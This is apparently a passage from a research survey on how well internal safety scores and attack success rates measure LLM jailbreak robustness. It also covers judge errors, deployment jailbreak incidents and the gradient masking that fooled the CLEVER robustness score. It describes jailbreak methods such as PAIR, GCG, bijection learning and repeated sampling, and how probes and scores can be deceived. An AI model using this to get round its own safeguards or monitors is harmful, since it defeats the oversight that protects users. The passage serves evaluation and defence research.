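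SafetyAUC clearly identifies the model whose refusal direction someone had removed. It does not separate the top four models, even though their rates of harmful answers range from 2.2% to 34.5%. Five of the six models are from the Qwen3 family, and three are versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model.

The 34.5% may be too high. The extra training discouraged plain refusals, so this model typically states that a request is illegal and then offers an alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the grader misclassified these answers as harmful instructions, but they also conclude that the model discloses harmful information even when it recognises the danger. Human reviewers would have to read the answers to determine whether the internal score or the grader is misleading.

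At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by no more than 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, it fell by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of harmful answers also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. A second score, safety headroom, also accounts for words that signal willingness to comply. It fell by 0.044 to 0.088 in three of the 4-bit models, but none of them gave more harmful answers than before.

Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend holding back a compressed model if either score declines by a statistically reliable amount. They argue that internal damage can appear before harmful behaviour does. This is possible, but showing it would require evidence that the compressed models with lower scores later prove easier to jailbreak, and they tested no jailbreaks. They reject any universal cutoff and state that passing the screen does not certify a model as safe.

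A model can also pass such a screen despite having a real weakness. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three safe models so that a small disturbance to their hidden states would make them comply. A fixed probe classified the altered models the same way as the originals.

### Internal graphs and four successful attacks

An attribution graph shows a model's computation in more detail. Its nodes are internal features, and its edges are estimates of how strongly one feature influences another on a given prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin et al., 2026) builds these graphs for only the early layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. It pairs each of 30 attack prompts with a harmless prompt and compares the two graphs in four ways. The study tests only one model, so its results are relevant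 to rating prompts rather than whole models.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with success (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | Share of features without a match in the other graph | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.48) |
| Safety suppression | Number of features that the attack weakens by more than half | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.00) |
| Attack emergence | Number of features that appear only under attack | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.61) |
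| Path rerouting | Average relative change in the 20 strongest paths | 0.46 (0.19 to 0.72) |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that path rerouting predicts attack success and that the first three measures do not. They write that only path rerouting's interval excludes zero, but in their table the intervals for graph deviation and safety suppression also narrowly exclude it. Path rerouting is the only measure with a significant p-value (0.010).

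Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so each success strongly affects the result. The successful attack with the highest rerouting value drew an answer that began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which looks like the start of a refusal. Wagle and colleagues counted it as a success because the answer went on to give technical content. If a stricter judge counted it as a failure, the correlation would fall to about 0.32 and the p-value rise to about 0.09.

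The sample is also too small to rule out the other three measures. If one of them had a true correlation of 0.3 with success, a study of 30 prompts would detect it only about a third of the time.

All four successes came from attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful request. Among the 11 attacks of this kind, the successes had rerouting values of at least 0.88 and the failures had values of at most 0.67. Wagle and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.8 classifies all 11 correctly, but they picked it after seeing the results. It would not separate successes from failures in the whole sample, because the published averages imply that some of the 19 other attacks, all of which failed, also had values above 0.8.

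They then ran 500 more pairs in which the harmless prompt and the attack were on unrelated topics. Forty-two attacks succeeded, enough for a much better test, but path rerouting was exactly zero for all 500 pairs. The measure compares paths that both graphs contain, and these pairs shared none. Its value therefore depends on the chosen harmless prompt as well as the attack, and with an unrelated prompt it cannot distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

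## Attack success rate, the outcome the internal scores are checked against

Wagle and colleagues' main result depends partly on how a judge counts a single answer. Researchers check most internal scores against judged attack results like this, usually an attack success rate (ASR). Errors in those results can make a good internal score look bad. They can also make a bad score look good if it shares the judge's errors.

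### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack tests to clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% on the standard one do, doctors use those figures to estimate survival among future patients. They would not compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other, however large the trial. An ASR likewise estimates an underlying probability, and comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the two probabilities are comparable.

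A threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as a harmful answer, which goals attackers are likely to have, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access, resources and number of tries. In an experiment, a judge stands in for the definition of harm and a list of requests stands in for the attackers' goals. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs, and a larger sample does not help meet either. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be meaningful to compare. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately estimate its own probability.

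The list of requests is one source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak comparison that had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. They found that of the ten requests in that category, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model can safely answer the two allowed requests, but a test against this ASR would count an internal score as wrong for rating them harmless.

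### Many tries against one

In another comparison on Llama-2-13B, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, the older automated attack. Their method leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its tokens. They drew 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a separate scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they drew one answer per request.

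If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. A request that works once in a hundred tries is almost certain to count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to give GCG 392 tries too, using the intermediate texts from its search.

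They then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request at every setting. On Llama-2-13B, the single-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), while the ASR over 49 tries rose with temperature. To illustrate, a hypothetical model that always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80 would have an ASR of 20% after either one try or 49. A model that answers every request one time in five would also have a single-try ASR of 20%, but its ASR after 49 tries would be practically 100%. Raising the temperature moved Llama-2-13B towards the second case.

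Temperature is a problem when validating a logit gap against attack success rate. It rescales the logits after the model computes them, so the gap is the same at every temperature, but the success rate over many tries can change greatly.

Repeating a plain request many times can rival sophisticated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama-2-7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the judges differed, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges would largely agree.

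Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a reason to take the caveat seriously. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to the same model 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests. A Qwen3 judge, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted a success on 25. Neither judge counted any successes with a single try per request. Repetition seems to expose weaknesses that one try misses, but the two judges disagree on half of the requests.

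The number of tries can also change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first found that rewriting the request beat an attack that uses a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, rewriting trailed by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. *MT-JailBench* (2026) finds a similar dependence in attacks that unfold over a conversation, where the ASR partly measures how much searching the attacker could do.

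### One attack with many settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the prompt template or the number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report results across all the settings they tried. They tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target model's answers. Bijection learning teaches the target model a code, then sends the request in it.

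| Attack and target | Settings tested | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Reporting only the best setting makes bijection learning look far more effective than it typically is, and also understates how many requests it can unlock. Maple and colleagues argue that different settings work on different requests, so an attacker can switch when one fails. This is their reply to the objection that the best setting is the right one to report because a competent attacker would use it.

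The average column depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings for bijection learning never worked, and leaving them out would raise the average from 16% to about 27%. In the last column, the attacker gets up to 36 tries per request, so its figures aren't comparable with another attack's single-try ASR. It is still the most relevant column for a developer who expects persistent attackers, as long as the number of settings is stated.

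### Counting the cost of an attack

An ASR over ten tries is the same whether a model complies on the first try or the tenth. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the attacker's effort, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. They add up the arithmetic operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. They then plot the success rate against this total and note the total at which the rate passes 50%.

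A set of prompt templates reached an ASR of 99% after ten steps on the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and 94% on one about 15 times larger. Reaching 50% on the larger model took 2.8 times as much computation with the templates and 20 times as much with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. However, one step of GCG takes roughly 15 times as much computation on a model 15 times larger, even if the larger model resists no better. Most of the twentyfold increase may therefore come from the computation needed to run the larger model.

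*Fair ASR* (2026) objects to this kind of accounting because it combines resources that limit attackers in different ways, and because outsiders usually can't know how much computation a closed model uses. The paper instead gives each attack the same number of calls to the target model. Calls are easy to count, but counting them leaves out the computation attackers do on their own machines, which is most of the computation in GCG.

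Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training.

| ASR after ten steps | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Prompt templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The training helped against PAIR but made the model easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used harmful requests in natural language, whereas GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. If an internal safety score rose after this training, it would agree with the attack success rate measured with PAIR but not with the one measured with GCG.

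### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

Suppose a share α of the attacks on a model really succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR. The expected ASR is then

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. In their example, half of the attacks on each model really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. These figures and the two ASRs are enough to calculate the judge's error rates.

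| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 = 80% | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

Model B appears 14 points more vulnerable because the judge flags its answers more readily. Solving the formula for α gives (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both models. This correction requires the judge's error rates on each model separately, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report them. They also cite a case in which two judges ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge gave an attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave the same attack 64% and 36%.

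Judge errors also limit how well an internal score can appear to perform. Suppose an internal score perfectly separates the real successes from the real failures on model A. Out of 100 attacks, the judge flags 46 answers, 38 of them harmful, and passes 54, 42 of them harmless. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the internal score, the score's AUROC measured against the judge's labels will be about 0.80 instead of 1.

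The AUROC can instead be too high if the judge and the score make the same mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three general-purpose language models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer reversed these models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. A first-token logit gap would probably make the same mistake, and a validation study would then count it as a correct prediction.

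Phrase-matching judges can overstate the attack success rate because they count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

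Repeated sampling makes these errors worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, 392 tries per request will produce an ASR of about 98% on a model that never gives a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels of answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of the labels (22%) agreed with the judge. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 answers per request. In one comparison, its ASR was the highest of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

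Four other judges, tested on an evenly balanced subset of these answers, were right only slightly more often than chance. That result probably understates how accurate judges are on typical answers, because people labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged. This left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right.

### Attackers who adapt

Benchmarks usually run a fixed set of attacks, which leaves out attackers who adapt to each defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which such adaptive attackers defeated most of a set of published defences whose creators had reported near-zero failure rates. The reported ASRs may have been accurate for the attacks tested and still been a poor guide to how the defences would perform against adaptive attackers.

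When an internal score correlates with a benchmark ASR, it is correlated with the results of one set of attacks, as scored by one judge. The tests of the logit gap and N-GLARE both provide this kind of evidence. Such a correlation does not establish that the score also predicts resistance to real attackers, who choose their own goals, keep trying and may target the score itself.

Attackers face a whole system, which can include content filters as well as the model. Li and Liu's test with Llama Guard showed that a filter can change which models are easiest to attack. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that two Llama models had ASRs below 30% across six attacks, but that jailbreaks which succeeded against them were more likely to get past content filters.

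Researchers can use attacks closer to real ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some came through Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and others from British and American government institutes. Still, these testers were looking for weaknesses to report, and criminals may have different goals and skills.

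### Jailbreaks seen in deployment

Records of real misuse could provide an outcome that does not depend on a benchmark. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that resells jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. These reports show that people pay for jailbroken access, but they don't give the number of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

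Model providers can see more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models. These models may resist misuse better, but they may also have had fewer users or misuse that went undetected. The company selected the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how often each model fails.

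A larger data set covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through automated safeguards and investigations, so misuse that evaded both is missing. A banned account may also not have involved a successful jailbreak, because the model may have refused the user or helped without one. Anthropic has since expanded its use of probes to detect high-risk behaviour. Testing a new probe against future bans would be partly circular, since similar probes would have helped to choose the cases.

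To calculate an AUROC, a developer needs both failed and successful attempts. Anthropic uses offline classifiers to look for both jailbreaks and jailbreak attempts, so a provider could assemble such a data set. Researchers would still have to check a sample of the labels by hand, including some conversations the classifiers had not flagged.

The bug bounty firm 0DIN offers a rougher comparison between models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of the firm's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figure of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the firm had finished testing. Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to resist these known attacks.

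The suspension followed a dispute over a jailbreak in deployment. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, testers of Anthropic's defences in January 2026 made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different requests. In June, within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke it. The US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. The two results are consistent, because testers had also found narrower jailbreaks in January, and Anthropic described the June jailbreak as narrow.

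The government and the company disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic says there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. CNAS proposes four criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works over long tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. A benchmark ASR gives some information about the first criterion and usually almost none about the other three. An internal score validated against that ASR would have the same gaps.

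### A success is still a proof

Attacks are still useful evidence despite these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many red-teaming exercises are meant only to find examples of bad behaviour, and their objections to comparing ASRs mostly do not apply to these. One genuinely harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, however many tries it took. An internal score, such as a small logit gap, can't prove this because it is not itself a harmful answer. However, even a thousand failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail.

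The example has to be genuine. A person can check a single answer carefully, which avoids most problems with automated judges, but people may still disagree about what counts as harm. In the Fable 5 case, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the prompts worked because they were ordinary requests for defensive security work.

Showing that a model can be jailbroken also does little to distinguish the strongest models. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that testers jailbroke every frontier model they examined, although newer safeguards made this much harder. It is therefore more useful to compare how much effort each model required. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Two months earlier, the institute had developed a stronger automated method for finding jailbreaks.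 Testing times from before and after that method are not comparable, because they could differ even for equally resistant models.

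## A robustness score for image classifiers that could be fooled

Researchers found the limits of attack tests on image classifiers years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. Attackers can often create adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers usually measured robustness by the size of the change a known attack needed. Weak attacks need larger changes than strong ones, so testing with a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

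*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that can be computed without attacking the classifier. They released it in January 2018, and by April a critic had shown how a fragile classifier could get a high score.

### Dividing the margin by the steepest rate

A classifier computes a logit for each class and picks the class with the highest. If it assigns a picture x to class c, its margin over another class j is

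g(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x)

The classifier can switch to class j only if the margin falls to zero. Suppose that one unit of change to the picture can change the margin by at most L, the steepest rate (mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant). A change of size d then lowers the margin by at most L × d, so it cannot flip the decision unless

d ≥ g(x) / L

The ratio g(x) / L is therefore a safe radius. Computing this ratio for each of the other classes and taking the smallest ratio covers every possible mistake.

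With a margin of 10 and a steepest rate of 2, the radius is 5. If the rate is really 200, the radius is 0.05. Underestimating the rate by a factor of 100 makes the classifier look 100 times as robust as the formula can guarantee.

A bare margin, such as the refusal–affirmation logit gap, is not divided by the steepest rate. Two classifiers with margins of 10 would look equally robust even if one had a radius of 5 and the other a radius of 0.05. A developer could also double every margin by doubling all the logits, without changing any decision. The ratio would stay the same because the steepest rate would double too.

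### Half a million sampled gradients

The margin is easy to compute, but nobody can check every point around a picture to find the steepest rate. CLEVER estimates it from random points within a distance R of the picture. The gradient of the margin at each point gives the steepest rate of change there. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the highest rate from each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes extreme values with a finite upper limit, to these 500 rates and used that limit as their estimate of the steepest rate. Because the samples all lie within R, the score cannot exceed R, which they set to 5.

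Weng and colleagues checked the score against two attacks on 11 classifiers. If an attack flips a decision with a change of 0.6, the true safe radius is at most 0.6, so a higher score must be wrong. On two large classifiers of photographs, the score was higher than the change an attack needed for at most 4% of pictures. On a third, Inception-v3, it was too high for 15% to 25%, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. They note that the excess was fairly small.

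Other results in the paper are less favourable. The bounded ReLU, one of the defences tested, caps the output of each neuron. The table gives averages for a small classifier of handwritten digits, with and without this defence.

| Wrong class the attack aims for | Size of successful attack, without → with defence | CLEVER score, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | 2.38 → 2.35 | 1.26 → 3.31 |
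| Random class | 2.01 → 1.92 | 1.23 → 2.57 |
| Runner-up class | 1.50 → 1.40 | 0.99 → 1.58 |

The defence made the classifier slightly easier to attack, but the score rose by between 60% and 163%. In all three rows, the defended classifier's average score exceeds the average size of a successful attack, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Weng and colleagues nevertheless took the higher scores as a sign that the defence worked. The cap may explain the error, because a neuron that has reached its cap has a gradient of zero, so samples taken there can understate how quickly the margin falls elsewhere.

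### A staircase in front of the model

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a way to produce this kind of error deliberately. Take a fragile classifier and round every pixel value before the classifier sees it:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

Here ceil means rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255, the rounding is barely visible, because digital pictures usually store about that many brightness levels. A graph of h looks like a staircase. On a flat step, a tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Random points almost never land exactly on the edge of a step, so practically all of the 512,000 sampled gradients will be zero. The estimated rate is then zero, and the score rises to its cap of 5.

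The classifier is as fragile as before, because an attacker who changes pixels by a few whole steps gets almost the same result as without the staircase. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the stronger attack needed an average change of less than 1 on each of the large photograph classifiers, so a score of 5 would be far too high.

One objection is that the theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps. Goodfellow answered this by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one-thousandth of each step, they are 1,000 times as steep as the original slope, and narrower ramps are steeper still. The formula remains correct, since the true steepest rate is now enormous and gives a tiny safe radius. But if the ramps are narrow enough, a finite sample will almost certainly miss them all, and the estimated steepest rate will still be zero.

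The same failure can happen by accident. The outputs of some neurons flatten out at extreme values, and a computer may round their tiny gradients to zero. Goodfellow's main practical complaint was that a user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the gradients have disappeared. This problem, called gradient masking, also defeats attacks that rely on gradients, so CLEVER shared one of the weaknesses of attack tests that it was supposed to avoid.

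### Going around the staircase

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is a tool for designers, who know what their own classifier contains. A designer can therefore leave out the staircase when computing gradients. The classifier still rounds the picture, but the program computes the gradient as if the rounded picture had been the input. This approximation is reasonable because rounding changes the picture so little.

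Weng and colleagues tested this on one large classifier with two such transformations, coarse rounding of the colours and JPEG compression. The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising sharply, and they concluded that neither transformation makes the classifier more robust. They also argued that CLEVER avoids one kind of numerical failure by using logits instead of probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1.

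This answers the objection when the evaluator knows about the staircase. It doesn't help an outsider who cannot inspect the classifier, or a designer whose classifier has learned to mask its gradients, because that classifier has no separate component to leave out. Using logits prevents flattening at the output but not in deeper neurons. Backpropagation computes the gradients, and Weng and colleagues say the score is reasonable "unless backpropagation fails", but they offer no test for such a failure.

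The reply also introduced a second version of the score that accounts for curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. On a small classifier, the two versions gave similar averages, such as 0.057 and 0.051 for the least likely class. The second version depends on the greatest curvature near the picture, which it also estimates from random samples, so it has the same basic weakness.

### Why an estimate of a bound is not a bound

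A successful attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change to the image. A guarantee requires a lower bound, meaning a size of change below which no attack can succeed. CLEVER estimates this lower bound, but Goodfellow pointed out that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound, so the score can't serve as a guarantee.

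In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis measured the difference. They built a method that computes the steepest rate exactly for very small networks and used it to check other methods. The table shows results for networks with 60 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s.

| Method | Guarantee | Average error in the steepest rate | Time |
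|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | Exact | 0% | 69 seconds |
| Simplified version of the exact method | Never too low | +39% | 0.2 seconds |
| FastLip | Never too low | +63% | 0.002 seconds |
| CLEVER | None | −37% | 21 seconds |

A rate that is 37% too low makes the radius about 1.6 times too large. The two guaranteed methods make the radius too small, which is the safe direction, and they were also much faster on these tiny networks. On another set of networks, CLEVER's rate was 28% too high, and a user can't correct for the error without knowing its direction.

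A small average error is not enough either. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's estimates with validated ones and finds that they differ by only about 1% on average. In one training run, however, CLEVER estimated the steepest rate at about 127 at one point and below 4 at every other point. The jump could have been real, and only the validated method showed that it was not.

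The same asymmetry applies to security in general, where a successful attack proves that a system is insecure but failed attacks don't prove that it is secure. Herley concludes from this in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that one successful attack can refute a claim that a measure is sufficient for security, but nothing can refute a claim that it is necessary. The counterexample would have to be a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure.

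Goodfellow's staircase is a counterexample to the claim that a high CLEVER score is sufficient for robustness. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples like this one.

Herley also describes a drawback of defining security as something measurable. If a secure password is defined as one that withstands many guesses, testers can verify that a password is secure without learning anything about whether its owner will be hacked. Defining a language model's safety as a large logit gap would have the same drawback. As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. A developer could predict that models with a logit gap above a certain value will resist a named attack on 95% of requests, and then run the attack.

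### Raising the score without raising security

The bounded ReLU and the staircase both raise the CLEVER score without making the classifier harder to attack. Training can have a similar effect on other measures. In adversarial training, a developer trains a classifier on pictures that an attack has altered, so that it learns to label them correctly. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a classifier trained on pictures altered by a weak attack, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient. The classifier labelled 77% of pictures correctly under that attack but 0% under a stronger attack that takes many steps.

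The classifier was more accurate under the weak attack than on unaltered pictures, only 71% of which it had labelled correctly. It learned to mask its gradients without being designed to, because training rewarded it for withstanding the weak attack and making the gradient misleading was one way to do that. Gomes notes that others have compared this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task.

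Gomes did not compute CLEVER scores for these classifiers, and the scores might not have been misleading. The classifiers' error rose steeply close to each picture before falling again, so CLEVER's random samples could have included points from the steep part.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A developer could train a language model to widen its logit gap and leave the model just as easy to jailbreak. Checking whether the model is safer then requires something the training did not target. In their fine-tuning test, Li and Liu did this by searching for new attack texts on the patched models.

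### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's decision on a given picture. Unlike a CLEVER score, its correctness doesn't depend on the strength of an attack or on whether a sample included the steepest point. For small changes to pixels, it provides a lower limit on the change needed to alter the decision, which attack tests can't.

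However, this takes a lot of computation. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that exact methods are practical only up to about 100,000 activations, and that faster methods were still hard to scale to large Transformers, the type of network behind language models. The faster methods are also conservative, so they may fail to certify a picture that is safe. Better algorithms can only partly solve these problems, because Jordan and Dimakis proved, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a close estimate of the steepest rate for every network.

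Looser guarantees are possible for larger networks. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) derived them for AlexNet and VGG-16, two well-known image classifiers, and reported the largest guaranteed safe radii then known for networks of that size.

A certificate also covers only one picture and one kind of change, so a proof about small pixel changes does not cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. This problem would be worse for a language model, because a jailbreak can reword an entire request. A certificate that covered every way of changing five words would not cover a role-play scenario that adds three paragraphs. The developer would have to define the set of permitted changes before proving anything, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that set.

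### Robustness measures across many classifiers

In 2023, Kim, Park and colleagues tested many robustness measures at once in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 image classifiers, varying eight aspects of the training, such as the architecture and the training method. They mainly studied how much less robust each classifier was on new pictures than on its training pictures, and no measure predicted this gap reliably across all settings. In an appendix, they also compared the measures with robustness itself, measured as accuracy on new pictures under attack.

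The average margin on unaltered pictures had a Kendall's τ of −0.14 with robustness, so the classifier with the larger margin was more robust in only about 43% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The margin on attacked pictures had a τ of 0.60, but that correlation is partly circular because an attack succeeds by making the margin negative. Local sensitivity, the measure most like CLEVER's denominator, had a τ of −0.40, so the less sensitive classifier was more robust in about 70% of pairs. Kim and colleagues used an attack to find that sensitivity, so it is not independent of attacks either.

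These correlations were too weak for precise predictions. Among the more robust classifiers, simple models that combined each measure with the average error under attack explained between 4% and 48% of the variation in robustness. Kim and colleagues warn against using a better value on some measure to call one classifier better than another. They measured robustness with a moderately strong attack because they estimated that the strongest standard attack would take at least a year on six graphics processors.

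A bare margin can still be useful within a single classifier. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 32 classifiers that had been adversarially trained or defended in similar ways. For each classifier, they ranked 10,000 test pictures by margin and by the smallest change that an attack needed to flip the decision. The two rankings agreed well in 30 of the 32 classifiers, with a τ of 0.68 to 0.85. The margin also identified the pictures that a small change could flip, with an AUROC of at least 0.93.

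They suggest this happens because these classifiers stretch distances by about the same factor around every picture. The steepest rate in CLEVER's formula would then be roughly constant within a classifier, so dividing the margins by it would barely change their order. The rate can differ between classifiers, which may be why the bare margin did so badly in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. The same could apply to language models, because in Li and Liu's tests one added token moved the logit gap much further on one model than on another.

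In the two exceptions, τ was only 0.28 and 0.43. Both classifiers were trained with methods designed to increase the distance between pictures and the decision boundary. Training for that distance directly may have weakened its link with the logit margin, although Ngnawé and colleagues do not say so and two cases are too few to tell. One of the two was among the most robust of the classifiers trained on the same pictures, so a margin can stop being informative even when the defence works. Ngnawé and colleagues measured all these correlations on ordinary test pictures and left tests on pictures designed to mislead the margin to future work.

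## Software severity scores and actual exploitation

Researchers checked CLEVER and similar robustness measures against attacks they ran themselves. Analysts of ordinary software can use better evidence, because security companies record which flaws criminals exploit. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, and many organisations use it to decide which flaws to fix first. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared these scores with recorded attacks and found that only about one in 28 flaws with medium or high scores had been exploited by real attackers.

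### Six answers and a formula

Security organisations used to rate the same flaw very differently. *CVSS Tutorial* mentions a 2006 flaw that the security company Symantec rated 8.8 out of 10 and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated 4.2. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, now maintains CVSS as a common standard, and the NVD publishes scores for the flaws in its catalogue.

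In version 2, the one Allodi and Massacci studied, an analyst answers six questions about a flaw. Three concern exploitability: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, and how often the attacker must log in. The other three concern impact, which is the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). These stand for the secrecy of data, its correctness, and whether the system keeps running. Each answer has a fixed weight, and NVD's *CVSS v2.0 Equations* combines the weights as follows:

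Exploitability = 20 × access × complexity × authentication

Impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

Base score = 1.176 × (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5)

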